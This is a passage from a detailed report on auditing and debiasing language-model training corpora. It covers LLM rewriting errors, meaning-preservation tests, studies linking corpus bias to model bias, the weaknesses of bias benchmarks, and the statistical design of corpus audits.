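| Invented content | 3.6% | 5.3% |

The smaller model finds more of the biased words but also flags unbiased text. Its median recognition score on the unbiased samples was 2, so at least half of them scored 2 or less. Such errors matter more in a corpus than in the test, where half of the samples were biased. If 20,000 of a million sentences are biased and a rewriter edits 10% of the others, it would make 98,000 needless edits and at most 20,000 useful ones.

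If the reported rates of invented content held for a million replaced phrases, between 36,000 and 53,000 of them would contain something that the original did not. Radwan and colleagues report no check of GPT-4o-mini's scores against human ratings. Such a check would be useful because *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) found that language models overestimate how effective their own rewrites are. Radwan's team presents its toolkit as an assistant for human reviewers, but nobody can review every edit to a web-scale corpus, so a developer could at best check a sample.

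Comparing a model's edits with those of experienced editors shows more clearly how much the model over-edits. In *Seeing Like an AI*, Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2024) used four prompts to have GPT-4 neutralise 200 sentences that Wikipedia's editors had also corrected. GPT-4 removed 79% of the words that the editors had removed, but these made up only 37% of all the words it removed.

| Words per sentence, leaving out common ones such as "the" | Removed | Added |
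|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia editors | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4 | 5.8 | 8.0 |

Editors mostly neutralise text by deleting words, while GPT-4 mostly added them. Additions are riskier because the model had no source for new information. With the simpler of two prompting methods, telling it to change only what was necessary raised its precision from 37% to 47% but lowered its recall from 77% to 67%. Some of the extra edits that lowered its precision were improvements, such as deleting the word "gimmick" where the editors had kept it. GPT-4 is now an old model, but newer ones still change a lot when asked for minimal edits.

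### What a rewrite can change

A rewrite can change who did what. One of Pryzant and colleagues' programs turned "Activists have filed a lawsuit" into "Critics have filed a lawsuit", although activists may be campaigning for something. When a user told the other program to change "massacre" in a sentence about a man responsible for an assassination and a massacre, the massacre became an "incident", and the sentence no longer indicated that anyone had died in it. Replacing pronouns can also make roles unclear. "Maria told Tom that she had lost his passport" becomes "Maria told Tom that they had lost their passport", which leaves open who lost it and whose it was.

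Human editors make such changes too, and models learn from them. In another pair, an editor changed a man's "exploitation" of leased labor between 1874 and 1894 to "use." The dates suggest convict leasing in the American South, where states rented out prisoners, most of them Black, to private companies. If so, "exploitation" was accurate, and replacing it with "use" obscures the prisoners' mistreatment.

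Rewriting can also change who makes a claim. In a headline about John McCain, Pryzant and colleagues' program changed "exposed as an unprincipled politician" to "described as an unprincipled politician." The change is right for an opinion, because "exposed" implies that the charge is true. But if an inquiry exposed a firm that paid women less, "described" would turn a finding into one side's opinion. The researchers note that a better system would check whether the implied claim is true.

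The opposite mistake is to treat a reported opinion as the writer's own. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that models marked a sentence as biased for reporting that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite. A rewriter that made this mistake with "The mayor called Roma people thieves" might produce "The mayor commented on Roma people", which protects the mayor and hides the insult from anyone studying racism.

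A rewrite can make a claim sound more or less certain. A Wikipedia article said that a herbal medicine clinic "can treat" certain conditions. An editor changed this to "treats", which sounds more certain and is hardly more neutral. GPT-4 wrote "claims to treat" with one prompt and "provides services" with another. "Claims to treat" is a good edit, but "provides services" omits the fact that the clinic offers treatment.

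Neutral rewriting does the most damage to an audit of group bias when it removes the group that a sentence is about. A program that treats "women" as a needlessly gendered word can change "Women were barred from voting" to "People were barred from voting." In Switzerland, men could vote in federal elections from 1848, but women could not until 1971. The original sentence accurately describes this discrimination, while the rewrite suggests that nobody could vote. A corpus full of such rewrites would describe restrictions without showing whom they affected.

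In "Two women asked for directions", "women" could become "people" with little loss of meaning, but in other sentences the same change would remove important information. A list of gendered words isn't enough to distinguish these cases. The program has to work out whether the sentence sets the group apart from others, as when it reports a law, pay gap, disease or attack that affected one group more than another.

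### Testing whether the meaning survived

Automatic tests of meaning often miss this distinction. The table applies two of these tests to small invented edits. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is true.

| Original | Rewrite | Original words kept | Original entails rewrite | Rewrite entails original | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women were barred from voting until 1971 | People were barred from voting until 1971 | 6 of 7 | Yes | No | No |
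| Women were barred from voting until 1971 | No woman could vote until 1971 | 2 of 7 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The chairman resigned | The chairperson resigned | 2 of 3 | Yes | No | Yes |

Word overlap is still a common measure, although it ranks the voting sentences in the wrong order by favouring the rewrite that leaves out the women. *AutoJourn* reports a score of about 0.96 out of 1 on ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the wording two texts share in the same order. A high score is easy to get when an edit changes only a word or two. On BLEU, a similar measure that runs to 100, Pryzant and colleagues' best program scored 93.9 against the editors' versions, while leaving every sentence unchanged scored 91.3. BLEU also correlated only weakly (0.16) with people's ratings of how much the meaning had changed.

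Embedding similarity, which measures how close the embeddings of two texts are, does better with paraphrases. It can score "barred from voting" and "could not vote" as similar although they share few words. But embeddings capture the subject of a text more reliably than its exact claim, so a sentence and its opposite can have similar embeddings. One wrong word in a long document barely changes the embedding.

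Checking entailment in both directions catches the change from "women" to "people". The original entails the rewrite if "people" means "some people", but the rewrite doesn't entail the original. A program that checked only the first direction would accept the edit. However, the two-way check also rejects changing "chairman" to "chairperson", because a chairperson need not be a man. Neutral rewriting removes information on purpose, and entailment doesn't show whether that information mattered. An auditor could require entailment in both directions for sentences about how a group is treated, and only from original to rewrite for the others.

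A claim-by-claim check splits the original into single statements and looks for each one in the rewrite, then does the reverse to find claims that the rewrite added. For the voting sentence, the claims would be that a ban existed, that it applied to women and that it ended in 1971. Unlike a single similarity score, the check shows which claim is missing. It works less well for claims that the sentence only implies, such as that men could vote, and it doesn't capture dialect, irony or tone. If a language model lists the claims, it can also omit the same detail that the rewriter dropped.

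People can judge how much a rewrite changes a text's meaning, but they disagree. Pryzant and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate the change from 0 (identical) to 4 (totally different). Agreement was only 0.33 on Krippendorff's alpha, compared with 0.65 for fluency. The editors' own versions scored 1.13, and one program's versions scored 0.76. Any rewriter can lower its score by changing less, so the program's lower score does not make it the better editor.

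Readers can also prefer a rewrite for reasons other than its neutrality. In a blind comparison, 147 crowdworkers chose GPT-4's version as more neutral than the Wikipedia editor's about 70% of the time. They also found it more fluent, and Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that its grammatical and stylistic changes influenced their judgments of neutrality. A reader without the article's sources can't tell whether an added detail is true. For a corpus audit, it would be better to ask raters the same specific questions about the original and the rewrite, such as who was barred from voting.

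### Texts that become more alike

Even if each rewrite is acceptable, thousands of them together can narrow the range of voices in a corpus. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, March 2026) used essays about self-driving cars that 86 university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The students had revised their drafts after comments from an expert. The researchers gave three models the same drafts and comments, with instructions ranging from improving the essay generally to correcting only the grammar, and compared how each revision moved the essay's embedding.

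The students made small revisions in different directions, while the models made larger ones in a common direction and moved the essays into a region where no student's essay had been. Some of this happened even when the models were told to make minimal edits or correct only the grammar. When told to make minimal edits, they used 31% to 56% fewer pronouns and 40% to 87% more adjectives. The students typically changed the share of any part of speech by less than 5%.

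The appearance of a single direction may be somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers reduced each embedding to the two dimensions with the most variation, and a consistent difference between human and model prose is likely to dominate those. The counts of pronouns and adjectives don't depend on this reduction, and they also show a uniform shift towards impersonal, formal writing.

The models changed the essays' arguments as well as their style. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and concluded that perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. A model asked to correct the grammar wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It reversed the comparison and dropped "perhaps" but kept the conclusion, which no longer followed. Overall, the models moved the essays towards support for the technology.

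Abdulhai and colleagues asked for better essays on one topic, which is a different task from rewriting a training corpus in neutral words. Encyclopedia articles also have fewer personal pronouns to lose. Still, the result suggests that rewriting with one model carries a greater risk of slanting a corpus than human editing does. If one model rewrites a million pages, any leaning it has goes into all of them, whereas the different leanings of thousands of human editors partly cancel out.

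Rewriting probably puts dialect at risk too. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tested six models on a tweet containing the words "But I ain't doing no dishes". Five preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room" as the next words. This is a single tweet and the models were not rewriting it, but a rewriter with that preference would standardise the second half of the sentence. Asking the model to keep the dialect may not help. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found that model-written text in African American Language (AAL) was stereotyped and extremely positive, and tended towards melodrama with stock characters. It would be safer not to rewrite AAL texts than to have a model imitate the dialect.

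Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine*, argue that training models on other models' output will harm small communities most. A model reproduces common patterns best, so its output contains less of the rare dialects and viewpoints, and the next model learns from that output. They base this argument on earlier research and report no new experiment. They acknowledge that the most catastrophic results often come from unrealistic tests in which generated text replaces real text instead of being added to it. Neutral rewriting, however, does replace the real text if the developer discards the originals. A single rewriting pass would do much less harm than many generations of training, but keeping the originals would easily avoid the problem.

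None of these studies rewrote a pretraining corpus and then compared the dialects, identity mentions and viewpoints in the two versions. That comparison would directly test the effects of rewriting, and developers who rephrase web pages on a large scale already have both versions.

### Gender-neutral but still mostly male

For gender, a before-and-after comparison exists, but only on a small corpus. In *From Showgirls to Performers*, Bartl and Leavy (2024) created a neutral version of Small Heap for research on fine-tuning models. They searched web text for words with prefixes or suffixes such as "man-", "-man" and "-girl", and chose a neutral replacement for each. The resulting list has 692 pairs, counting plurals, and replaces "crewman" with "crew member" and "hitman" with "assassin". A separate program changed "he" and "she" to "they". In the paper's example, "He told newsmen" becomes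 "They told reporters".

Bartl and Leavy argue that a chairman and a chairwoman do the same job, and that a model can associate "chairperson" with people of any gender, including those who are neither men nor women. The argument is convincing for job titles and for people in general, but weaker for "He told newsmen", where the pronoun refers to a particular man and the rewrite may suggest several people. The program left names of people and organisations alone but otherwise replaced words without considering context, and the researchers acknowledge that some sentences may have become ungrammatical or nonsensical.

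Görge and colleagues counted gendered words in both versions. The Demographic Representation score (DR) fell from 0.216 to 0.145, meaning that men's share of the gendered mentions fell from 71.6% to 64.5%. The score would not have changed if the program had removed the same proportion of male and female words. Based on these shares, a male mention was about 28% less likely to remain than a female one, perhaps because more of the male mentions were pronouns or words like "spokesman". The remaining words, presumably including many like "king" and "son", were still mostly male.

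The lower score also doesn't mean that the corpus is about more women. The program added no one, and it kept people's names, so a reader can usually still tell that "Karl" is a man when the text calls him "they". If a corpus consisted of 5,000 surgeon profiles, all of men, a perfect rewriter would remove every gendered word. The DR would then be undefined, because it would divide zero by zero, but all 5,000 surgeons would still be men. An auditor who wants to know who is in a corpus therefore has to count pronouns before the rewriting, or count names instead.

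## Whether bias in the corpus becomes bias in the model

People audit and edit corpora because they expect a model trained on less biased text to be less biased. Researchers seldom test this directly, because few can afford to train a large model twice, once on each version of a corpus. They rely instead on cheaper evidence, such as results from copies of a model saved during training, fine-tuning experiments and very small models. This evidence shows fairly clearly that models absorb the word associations in their training text, but it is much less clear that editing the text makes a model fairer by a predictable amount.

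### When a model picks up stereotypes

In November 2026, Yahia and colleagues published tests of over 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its training. Most of the tests used pairs of sentences, such as one saying Italy is full of lazy people and one saying it is full of diligent people. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, adjusted for length. A score of 50% is supposed to mean no preference. The sentences came from two published benchmarks, StereoSet (2,106 pairs) and a revised version of CrowS-Pairs (1,677 pairs).

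The CrowS-Pairs score of OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, rose from 46.1% before training to 54.9% after 10,000 steps and 58.1% after 130,000 steps, 6.8% of the way through pretraining. The rest of pretraining raised the score only 1.6 points, to 59.7%, and it was the same after fine-tuning. Larger OLMo 2 models and Pythia, an older open model, also acquired most of their bias early.

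Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing has to happen during pretraining, which their results make plausible but don't establish. Developers normally shuffle pretraining text, so the first 7% is a sample of the same mixture as the rest. When the score levels off, the model has probably learned the mixture's common associations, but different text might still change them. OLMo 2's developers switched to a different mixture late in training and the score barely moved, but that mixture wasn't designed to reduce bias.

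Bias also rose with language skill. Across the checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, the CrowS-Pairs score correlated at 0.90 with a measure of how well the model predicts the last word of a passage. The correlation is weak evidence that one causes the other, since any two quantities that rise during training will correlate. Still, it raises the possibility that damaging a model's command of language would also lower its bias score.

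### What word associations can explain

To connect the scores to the training text, Yahia and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI), the chance-corrected measure of co-occurrence. For each pair of sentences they calculated a difference:

ΔPMI = PMI(group word, stereotyped word) − PMI(group word, alternative word)

The team counted words as occurring together if they were within 40 words of each other. In the example, ΔPMI is positive if "Italy" is more strongly associated with "lazy" than with "diligent". They then checked whether the models preferred the stereotype more often in pairs with a high ΔPMI, controlling for sentence length and word frequency.

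Bias counts from the training corpus correlated with the model's preferences in both OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B. The correlation was absent before training, statistically significant from step 2,000 onwards, and positive for most types of bias. The published results show it only in charts, without the coefficients, so it is hard to say how much of a model's preference the corpus counts explain.

This result covers only a small part of what auditors look for, because it compares word associations in the corpus with those in the model. Co-occurrence counts do not distinguish a stereotype from its rebuttal, and the benchmark only measures which of two wordings the model assigns a higher probability. A correlation between the counts and the benchmark scores shows that models learn which words go together, but not whether they learn more prejudice from text that endorses a stereotype than from text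 that rejects it. Training two models on corpora with identical word pairs and opposite claims could test this, but Yahia's team did not do so.

The experiment's measures are even less suited to detecting structural bias. A model trained on a newspaper that mostly quotes men may learn to write stories that mostly quote men. Neither ΔPMI nor a choice between "lazy" and "diligent" would reveal this. A benchmark of sentence pairs also can't detect that a model never mentions Sikhs unless asked about them, because every question about a group already names it.

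### Changing the recipe

A correlation doesn't show what happens when someone changes the text. Yahia and colleagues therefore compared 25 models that other researchers had trained on different selections of data, called recipes. Each model had about a billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens. Scores ranged from 52.0% to 59.8% on CrowS-Pairs and from 59.4% to 63.7% on StereoSet.

Few changes had a consistent effect. Removing Reddit from one corpus brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both benchmarks but moved the race scores in opposite directions. Keeping only the 10% of documents that a quality classifier ranked highest raised one corpus's CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points and lowered another's by 1.9.

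Mixing two corpora seemed to produce a stranger result. The table shows the scores for mixtures of DCLM-Baseline and Dolma 1.7, which are both mostly web text.

| DCLM-Baseline | Dolma 1.7 | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 61.0% | 56.2% |
| 25% | 75% | 61.8% | 57.7% |
| 50% | 50% | 61.4% | 58.6% |
| 75% | 25% | 63.5% | 58.6% |
| 100% | 0% | 61.9% | 59.2% |

On StereoSet, the 75/25 mixture is more biased than either of its sources, but chance is the simplest explanation. The excess over pure DCLM-Baseline is only about 33 of the 2,106 pairs, and the 95% intervals overlap. On CrowS-Pairs there is no excess, and the score rises steadily from one source to the other. If the StereoSet effect were real, auditing two corpora separately would not be enough to predict what a model learns from both.

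Chance strongly influences these scores. A random seed determines a model's starting weights and the order in which it reads the texts. Ten Pythia models with 410 million parameters, trained on the same data with different seeds, differed by up to 3.9 points on CrowS-Pairs and 2.9 on StereoSet. For stereotypes about physical appearance, their scores ranged from 45.8% to 65.3%. That category has only 72 pairs, so this range amounts to a difference of 14 pairs. A developer who cleaned a corpus and saw this score fall by ten points could not tell whether the cleaning had worked.

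This comparison used only one seed for each of the 25 recipes, so some of the apparent effect of the data may be due to the choice of seed. On CrowS-Pairs, the standard deviation was 1.77 points across recipes and 1.21 points across seeds. If the choice of seed affects the larger models as much as it affected the smaller ones, it accounts for about 47% of the variance (the standard deviation squared) between recipes on CrowS-Pairs and 54% on StereoSet.

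In the one recipe that stands out, a classifier for educational text selected the top 3% of DCLM-Baseline. The model trained on this selection scored 52.0% on CrowS-Pairs, against 59.2% for the model trained on the full corpus. That gap is larger than the whole spread between seeds, and the intervals do not overlap, although the StereoSet score fell by only two points. The choice of text can evidently change a model's bias. But FineWeb-Edu, which was built with a similar classifier, contains almost no African American Language (AAL), and CrowS-Pairs does not measure that loss.

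### Following occupations from corpus to chatbot

In an earlier study, *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) compared the Dolma corpus with text written by OLMo 7B, a predecessor of OLMo 2 that was trained on Dolma. They retrieved 100,000 documents for each of 220 occupations and counted male and female words in the sentences that mentioned the occupation. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male words, led by "homemaker" at 84.8%.

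They then had three versions of the model write over 3 million texts about the same occupations. For each occupation they measured how far the shares of male and female words were from one half, and averaged the distances. The average was 0.25 in Dolma and 0.35 in the texts by the base model, which had only been pretrained. The base model's shares also correlated strongly with those in the corpus across prompts and settings. Thaler and colleagues conclude that the model amplifies the imbalance in its training data.

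Some of the amplification may come from how the team counted gendered words. In the corpus, "The engineer kissed his wife" adds one male and one female word to the count for engineers, which moves their gender ratio closer to even. The team would discard the same sentence if the model wrote it, because they kept only generated texts whose gendered words all belonged to one gender. Applying that rule to the corpus would show how much of the amplification remains.

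Fine-tuning reversed the direction of the bias. The version trained on example answers had an average distance of 0.21. The version that also learned from ranked answers had 0.25, the same as the corpus, but it overrepresented women in most occupations. An auditor who compared only those two scores would conclude that the bias had not changed.

The fine-tuning text does not obviously explain the reversal. In the example answers, 61% of the gendered words near occupations were male. The preferred answers in the ranked set also leaned male, but less than the rejected ones, and Thaler and colleagues suggest the model learned to move away from the rejected answers. The prompts are another possible cause, because the base model continued unfinished sentences while the fine-tuned versions answered questions. Still, when Zheng and colleagues asked models to invent American chief executives, most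 of the characters were women, so the pattern is not unique to OLMo.

This can be consistent with the finding that fine-tuning leaves bias scores almost unchanged, because a model can write about women more often in every occupation and still treat nurses as more likely than mechanics to be women. Thaler and colleagues found something like this, since their fine-tuned models added fewer women to manual jobs than to others. Yahia and colleagues also copied internal states between small models before and after fine-tuning. The copied states restored a preference for stereotypes about as well as a model's own states did, so fine-tuning had apparently left the underlying associations in place.

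### Why a fine-tuning experiment needs three conditions

Fine-tuning an existing model on edited text costs far less than pretraining a new one, so most tests of debiased corpora work this way. The usual comparison is between the untouched model and the model fine-tuned on the debiased text. It has a serious flaw, because fine-tuning changes a model whatever text it uses. A third model, fine-tuned on the original text, separates the two effects:

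total change = (tuned on original text − untouched) + (tuned on debiased text − tuned on original text)

The first bracketed term is the effect of fine-tuning itself, and the second is the effect of debiasing. Görge and colleagues included all three conditions when they tested their edited versions of the Small Heap corpus on Qwen3-0.6B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B, whose names give their size in billions of parameters. For the original-text condition, they kept only sentences that mention gender and matched the amount of text to the debiased versions, because a larger or more varied set could itself have changed the result.

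The table shows results for the largest model. The debiased text omits strong stereotypes and includes checked swaps from male to female words. RedditBias compares how a model scores comments about different groups, HONEST tests for hurtful completions, and BBQ consists of multiple-choice questions about people. HellaSwag tests ability.

| Test | Best score | Untouched | Original text | Debiased text |
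|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedditBias | 0 | −4.75 | −1.16 | −1.55 |
| HONEST | Low | 0.147 | 0.124 | 0.121 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 50% | 64.1% | 60.3% | 62.5% |
| BBQ | 0 | 0.112 | 0.016 | 0.077 |
| HellaSwag | High | 60.0% | 53.6% | 54.6% |

The model tuned on debiased text did worse than the one tuned on the original text on three of the four bias tests, and only slightly better on HONEST. It beat the untouched model on all four, so debiasing would look like a success if the original-text column were left out. Across all three models, the debiased version beat the untouched model in 9 of 12 comparisons but beat the version tuned on the original text in only 4.

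The reason ordinary text reduces bias scores is unclear. News and encyclopedia articles may be tamer than the average web page. The 8-billion-parameter model also lost over six points on HellaSwag. Bias scores rise as a model learns language, so losing some ability could lower them. In either case, the debiasing did not cause the improvement.

Görge and colleagues point out that much of the earlier work lacked this control, including Bartl and Leavy's test of their gender-neutral version of Small Heap. When Görge's team fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama on that neutral version, the model did worse on all four bias tests than when they fine-tuned it on the original text.

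These figures don't prove that debiasing did harm. The team reports one run per condition, with a fixed seed and no confidence intervals. The CrowS-Pairs percentages are consistent with a set of 320 pairs, the number of gender pairs in the revised benchmark, so the difference between 60.3% and 62.5% would be seven pairs. The debiased set also had only 18.7 million tokens, while Llama 3 was trained on roughly 15 trillion, about 800,000 times as many. A null result from so little text doesn't show how debiasing a pretraining corpus would affect a model.

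### Swaps that overshoot

Görge and colleagues also wrote a simpler test that fits their edits more closely. A model completes sentences such as "The nurse is a" 100 times each, for ten stereotypically female jobs and ten stereotypically male ones. They scored the completions with the Demographic Representation score (DR), which measures how far the groups' shares are from equal. With only two groups, DR converts easily into the share of gendered words that are female.

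| Model | Jobs | Untouched | Original text | Plain swaps | Checked swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Female | 71% | 60% | 85% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Male | 21% | 20% | 64% | 47% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Female | 73% | 72% | 88% | 87% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Male | 25% | 19% | 59% | 51% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Female | 78% | 85% | 98% | 95% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Male | 36% | 29% | 85% | 65% |

Here the data clearly changed the models. Fine-tuning on the original text left the stereotypically male jobs mostly male, while the two kinds of swap made them between 47% and 85% female. The 85% figure came from plain swaps in the smallest model.

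This happened because the one-sided swapping added female engineers but no male nurses. Jobs stereotyped as female therefore became more strongly associated with women than they were with the original text, which Görge and colleagues call over-correction. The result was poor for nurses, whose stereotype grew stronger, and mixed for engineers.

The swaps did narrow the gap between female and male jobs. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the female share was 40 percentage points higher for female jobs than for male jobs after tuning on the original text, and 27 points higher after tuning on checked swaps. The gap also narrowed in the other two models, though in Qwen this is partly because a share already at 95% has little room to rise. Measuring only the distance from equal shares would hide this improvement, because the share for female jobs moved further from one half.

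The corpus score also predicted the outcome poorly. The text with checked swaps probably still had a male majority of about 58%, yet the models trained on it made even the stereotypically male jobs between 47% and 65% female. This is possibly because the checked version skips history and politics, so the added women were concentrated in everyday sentences about unnamed people, the ones most like "The engineer is a". DR averages over the whole corpus, so it doesn't show where the changes are.

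### Training small models from scratch

Pretraining a model on edited text avoids having to undo what it has already learned. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, made this practical by using very small models. Their corpus had 100 million words, about what a 13-year-old has heard, and included children's books, subtitles and speech to children. One training run took about 30 GPU-hours, compared with over 500 for BERT.

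In one experiment, researchers added a gender-swapped copy of every sentence with a gendered word, which made the corpus 59% larger. The resulting model was less biased than one trained on the original corpus, and after some delay it became nearly as good at language. For comparison, they trained another model on the original corpus plus the same number of randomly chosen duplicate sentences. That model's bias fell only a little, so the reduction came mainly from the swaps, not the repetition. Four runs with different seeds gave similar results.

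They also removed every sentence that a classifier labelled toxic or hateful, about 3.4% of the corpus. Bias fell substantially, and language skill fell slightly. Removing an equal number of harmless sentences hurt language skill just as much but did not reduce bias as much. This is good evidence that toxic text contributes to bias, at least in a model this small.

Rewriting the toxic sentences with Llama-3.3-70B while preserving their meaning worked much less well, and bias fell surprisingly little. Trhlik and colleagues suspect that the rewriting model brought its own biases into the corpus. A simpler explanation is that preserving the sentences' meaning also preserved their stereotypes, in politer wording. Comparing the claims before and after rewriting would help to decide between these explanations.

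The controls make these experiments more convincing than most, and the results support the premise behind corpus audits better than the fine-tuning results do. It is less certain that they apply to large models. Trhlik and colleagues argue that they do, because about eight debiasing methods affected their small model and BERT in similar ways, with a correlation of 0.98. This was a canonical correlation, which weights the bias and performance scores to make the two models agree as closely as possible, so a high value is weaker evidence with so few methods. BERT is also tiny by present standards and fills in missing words instead of writing text. The team presents the small models as a way to find promising methods, which researchers then have to test on larger ones.

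### What the bias benchmarks measure

All these results depend on tests of model bias whose scores only partly agree. Across the 25 recipes, the published totals for CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet correlate at about 0.65. Trhlik and colleagues also found only a limited correlation between the two scores and averaged them. The average is steadier than either score, but it can't show when an edit improves one and worsens the other.

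Tests can disagree without any of them being wrong. HONEST measures hurtful completions and CrowS-Pairs measures preferences between sentences, so swapping pronouns could easily change one result without changing the other. But some of the tests do have problems.

One is the meaning of 50%. The table shows how often OLMo 2 1B preferred the stereotyped sentence in CrowS-Pairs.

| Type of stereotype | Pairs | Before training | After pretraining | After fine-tuning |
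|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,677 | 46.1% | 59.7% | 59.7% |
| Gender | 320 | 56.9% | 64.7% | 65.6% |
| Race or colour | 508 | 52.6% | 59.5% | 56.3% |
| Religion | 111 | 20.7% | 43.2% | 44.1% |
| Sexual orientation | 93 | 28.0% | 44.1% | 40.9% |
| Physical appearance | 72 | 43.1% | 62.5% | 70.8% |

A model with random weights has learned nothing about religion, yet it scored the stereotype higher in only 21% of the religious pairs. The adjustment for length is a likely reason. An untrained model gives every token about the same probability, and the score divides a sentence's log-probability by its length in bytes, so a sentence with longer words scores higher. If "Christians" and "Muslims" are one token each, the sentence about Christians scores higher because "Christians" has more letters.

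Pretraining raised the religion score by over 22 points, the largest rise in the table, to 43%. Compared with 50%, that final score looks like a slight preference for the opposite of the stereotype. The gender score rose by only 8 points but ended much higher. The comparison between the two biases therefore depends on the starting point, and an auditor who knows only the final scores would probably conclude that the model learned gender bias more strongly.

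Models can also assign a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence for reasons unrelated to the group. Yahia and colleagues added noise to a model's representation of the group word to obscure it. In OLMo 2 1B, this removed about 40% of the preference for gender stereotypes in StereoSet and just over half for race and profession. Some of the rest may be due to other clues in the sentence or to noise that did not hide the word completely. But a model may also assign "lazy" a higher probability than "diligent" whichever country the sentence is about.

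BBQ has a different weakness. Small models often favour one of its three answer letters regardless of the question. The stereotyped answers are spread about evenly over A, B and C, so a model that always answers A gets a bias score near zero. Yahia and colleagues found strong letter preferences in OLMo 2 1B and 7B, even after fine-tuning. A low BBQ bias score from a model of this size, including those Görge's team fine-tuned, could therefore mean that the model is fair or that its answers barely depend on the question. Checking how often the model chooses each letter would help distinguish the two.

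## How an audit is designed and tested

A corpus audit can mislead as easily as a benchmark for model bias. A detector returns a number for any text, but that number doesn't show how many biased passages the detector missed or how many harmless ones it flagged. The reliability of the result depends on seven decisions: the harm, the groups, the unit of text, the sample, the detector, the human check and the report. This section uses the example of an invented company that wants to fine-tune a model to rank job applications. Its corpus is a million sentences from old references and staff appraisals, with 30 sentences per document.

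### Choosing the harm, the groups and the unit

An audit starts by specifying the harm, because the harm determines what counts as a finding. "Gender bias" is too vague to search for, so auditors describe who would suffer and how, as Blodgett and colleagues ask of every study of bias. An example is "the model may rank women lower because referees call women kind and men capable." A toxicity filter would be the wrong detector for this harm, since recommendations rarely contain insults.

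Auditors also need to state why they chose their groups. Görge and colleagues say they chose the five religions with the most members worldwide, but their list includes Judaism and omits Sikhism, which has more followers. Antisemitism is a good reason to examine how an English corpus treats Jews, but it is a different reason from size, and an auditor who relied on it would have to ask which other groups face similar hostility.

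An audit that compares women with men and then old with young could miss bias against a combination of groups. For example, referees might treat older women worse than both older men and younger women. Combined groups are harder to audit because they are small. If 2% of the company's documents concern women over 60, a random sample of 1,000 documents will contain about 20 of them. The auditor should also set the reference shares at this stage, before the results can influence the choice.

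An audit of the same corpus can give different results depending on whether it counts sentences or documents. If 1% of the company's sentences were biased and scattered at random, 26% of its 30-sentence documents would contain at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰), though in practice biased sentences cluster and the share would be lower. Similarly, a detector that wrongly flags 5% of harmless sentences would flag something in 79% of the documents that contain no bias, if its errors were independent. A company that plans to delete whole documents therefore needs the detector's error rates for documents, not sentences.

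Some harms appear only at the level of the whole document. A reference letter that praises a woman's kindness for a page and never mentions her results may not contain a single biased sentence.

### Drawing the sample

People can read only a small part of a million sentences, so the auditor needs a random sample, in which every sentence has a known chance of selection. The first thousand lines of a file aren't a suitable sample because they may all come from one source. If the company has already filtered the corpus, the auditor should also sample the discarded text to find out whose writing the filter removed.

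Sentences from one document tend to resemble each other, so they carry less information than the same number from different documents. A standard formula estimates the loss:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of sentences, m is the number taken from each document, and ρ measures how alike the labels within a document are, from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (identical). With a ρ of 0.2, 20 sentences from each of 50 documents give only as much information as 208 independent sentences. Taking one sentence from each of 1,000 documents avoids this loss, although annotators may have to read the surrounding text to judge each one.

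### Why most flags are wrong when bias is rare

The company's detector has a recall of 80% and a specificity of 95%, meaning that it correctly leaves alone 95% of harmless sentences. Because only 1% of the sentences are biased, most of the sentences it flags are harmless.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmless | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
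| Total | 57,500 | 942,500 | 1,000,000 |

The detector flags 5.75% of the corpus, nearly six times the true share of biased sentences, and only about 14% of the sentences it flags are biased. There are 99 harmless sentences for every biased one, so even its low false-alarm rate produces far more false flags than true ones. If the company deleted everything flagged, it would lose 49,500 harmless sentences to remove 8,000 biased ones.

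On a test set in which half the sentences are biased, the same detector would have a precision of 94%. Developers often publish results on balanced sets like this, but those results are a very poor guide to precision on ordinary text. Precision also depends on which error a developer tries to reduce. In the company's corpus, raising recall from 80% to 100% would raise precision only to 17%, while raising specificity from 95% to 99.5% would raise it to 62%.

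### Correcting the share of biased text

The auditor can still work out the true share if the error rates are known. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 for screening tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models that label text. Flags come from two sources, biased sentences that the detector catches and harmless ones that it flags by mistake. If θ is the true share of biased text, then:

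flag rate = recall × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

For the company, this is (0.0575 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.0075 / 0.75, which is 1%. The formula recovers the right share, but it doesn't identify which flags are wrong.

The result is only as accurate as the error rates used to calculate it. With the flag rate fixed at 5.75% and recall at 80%, small changes in the assumed specificity change the result substantially.

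| Assumed specificity | Corrected share of biased sentences |
|---|---|
| 96% | 2.3% |
| 95.5% | 1.7% |
| 95% | 1.0% |
| 94.5% | 0.3% |
| 94% | Below zero |

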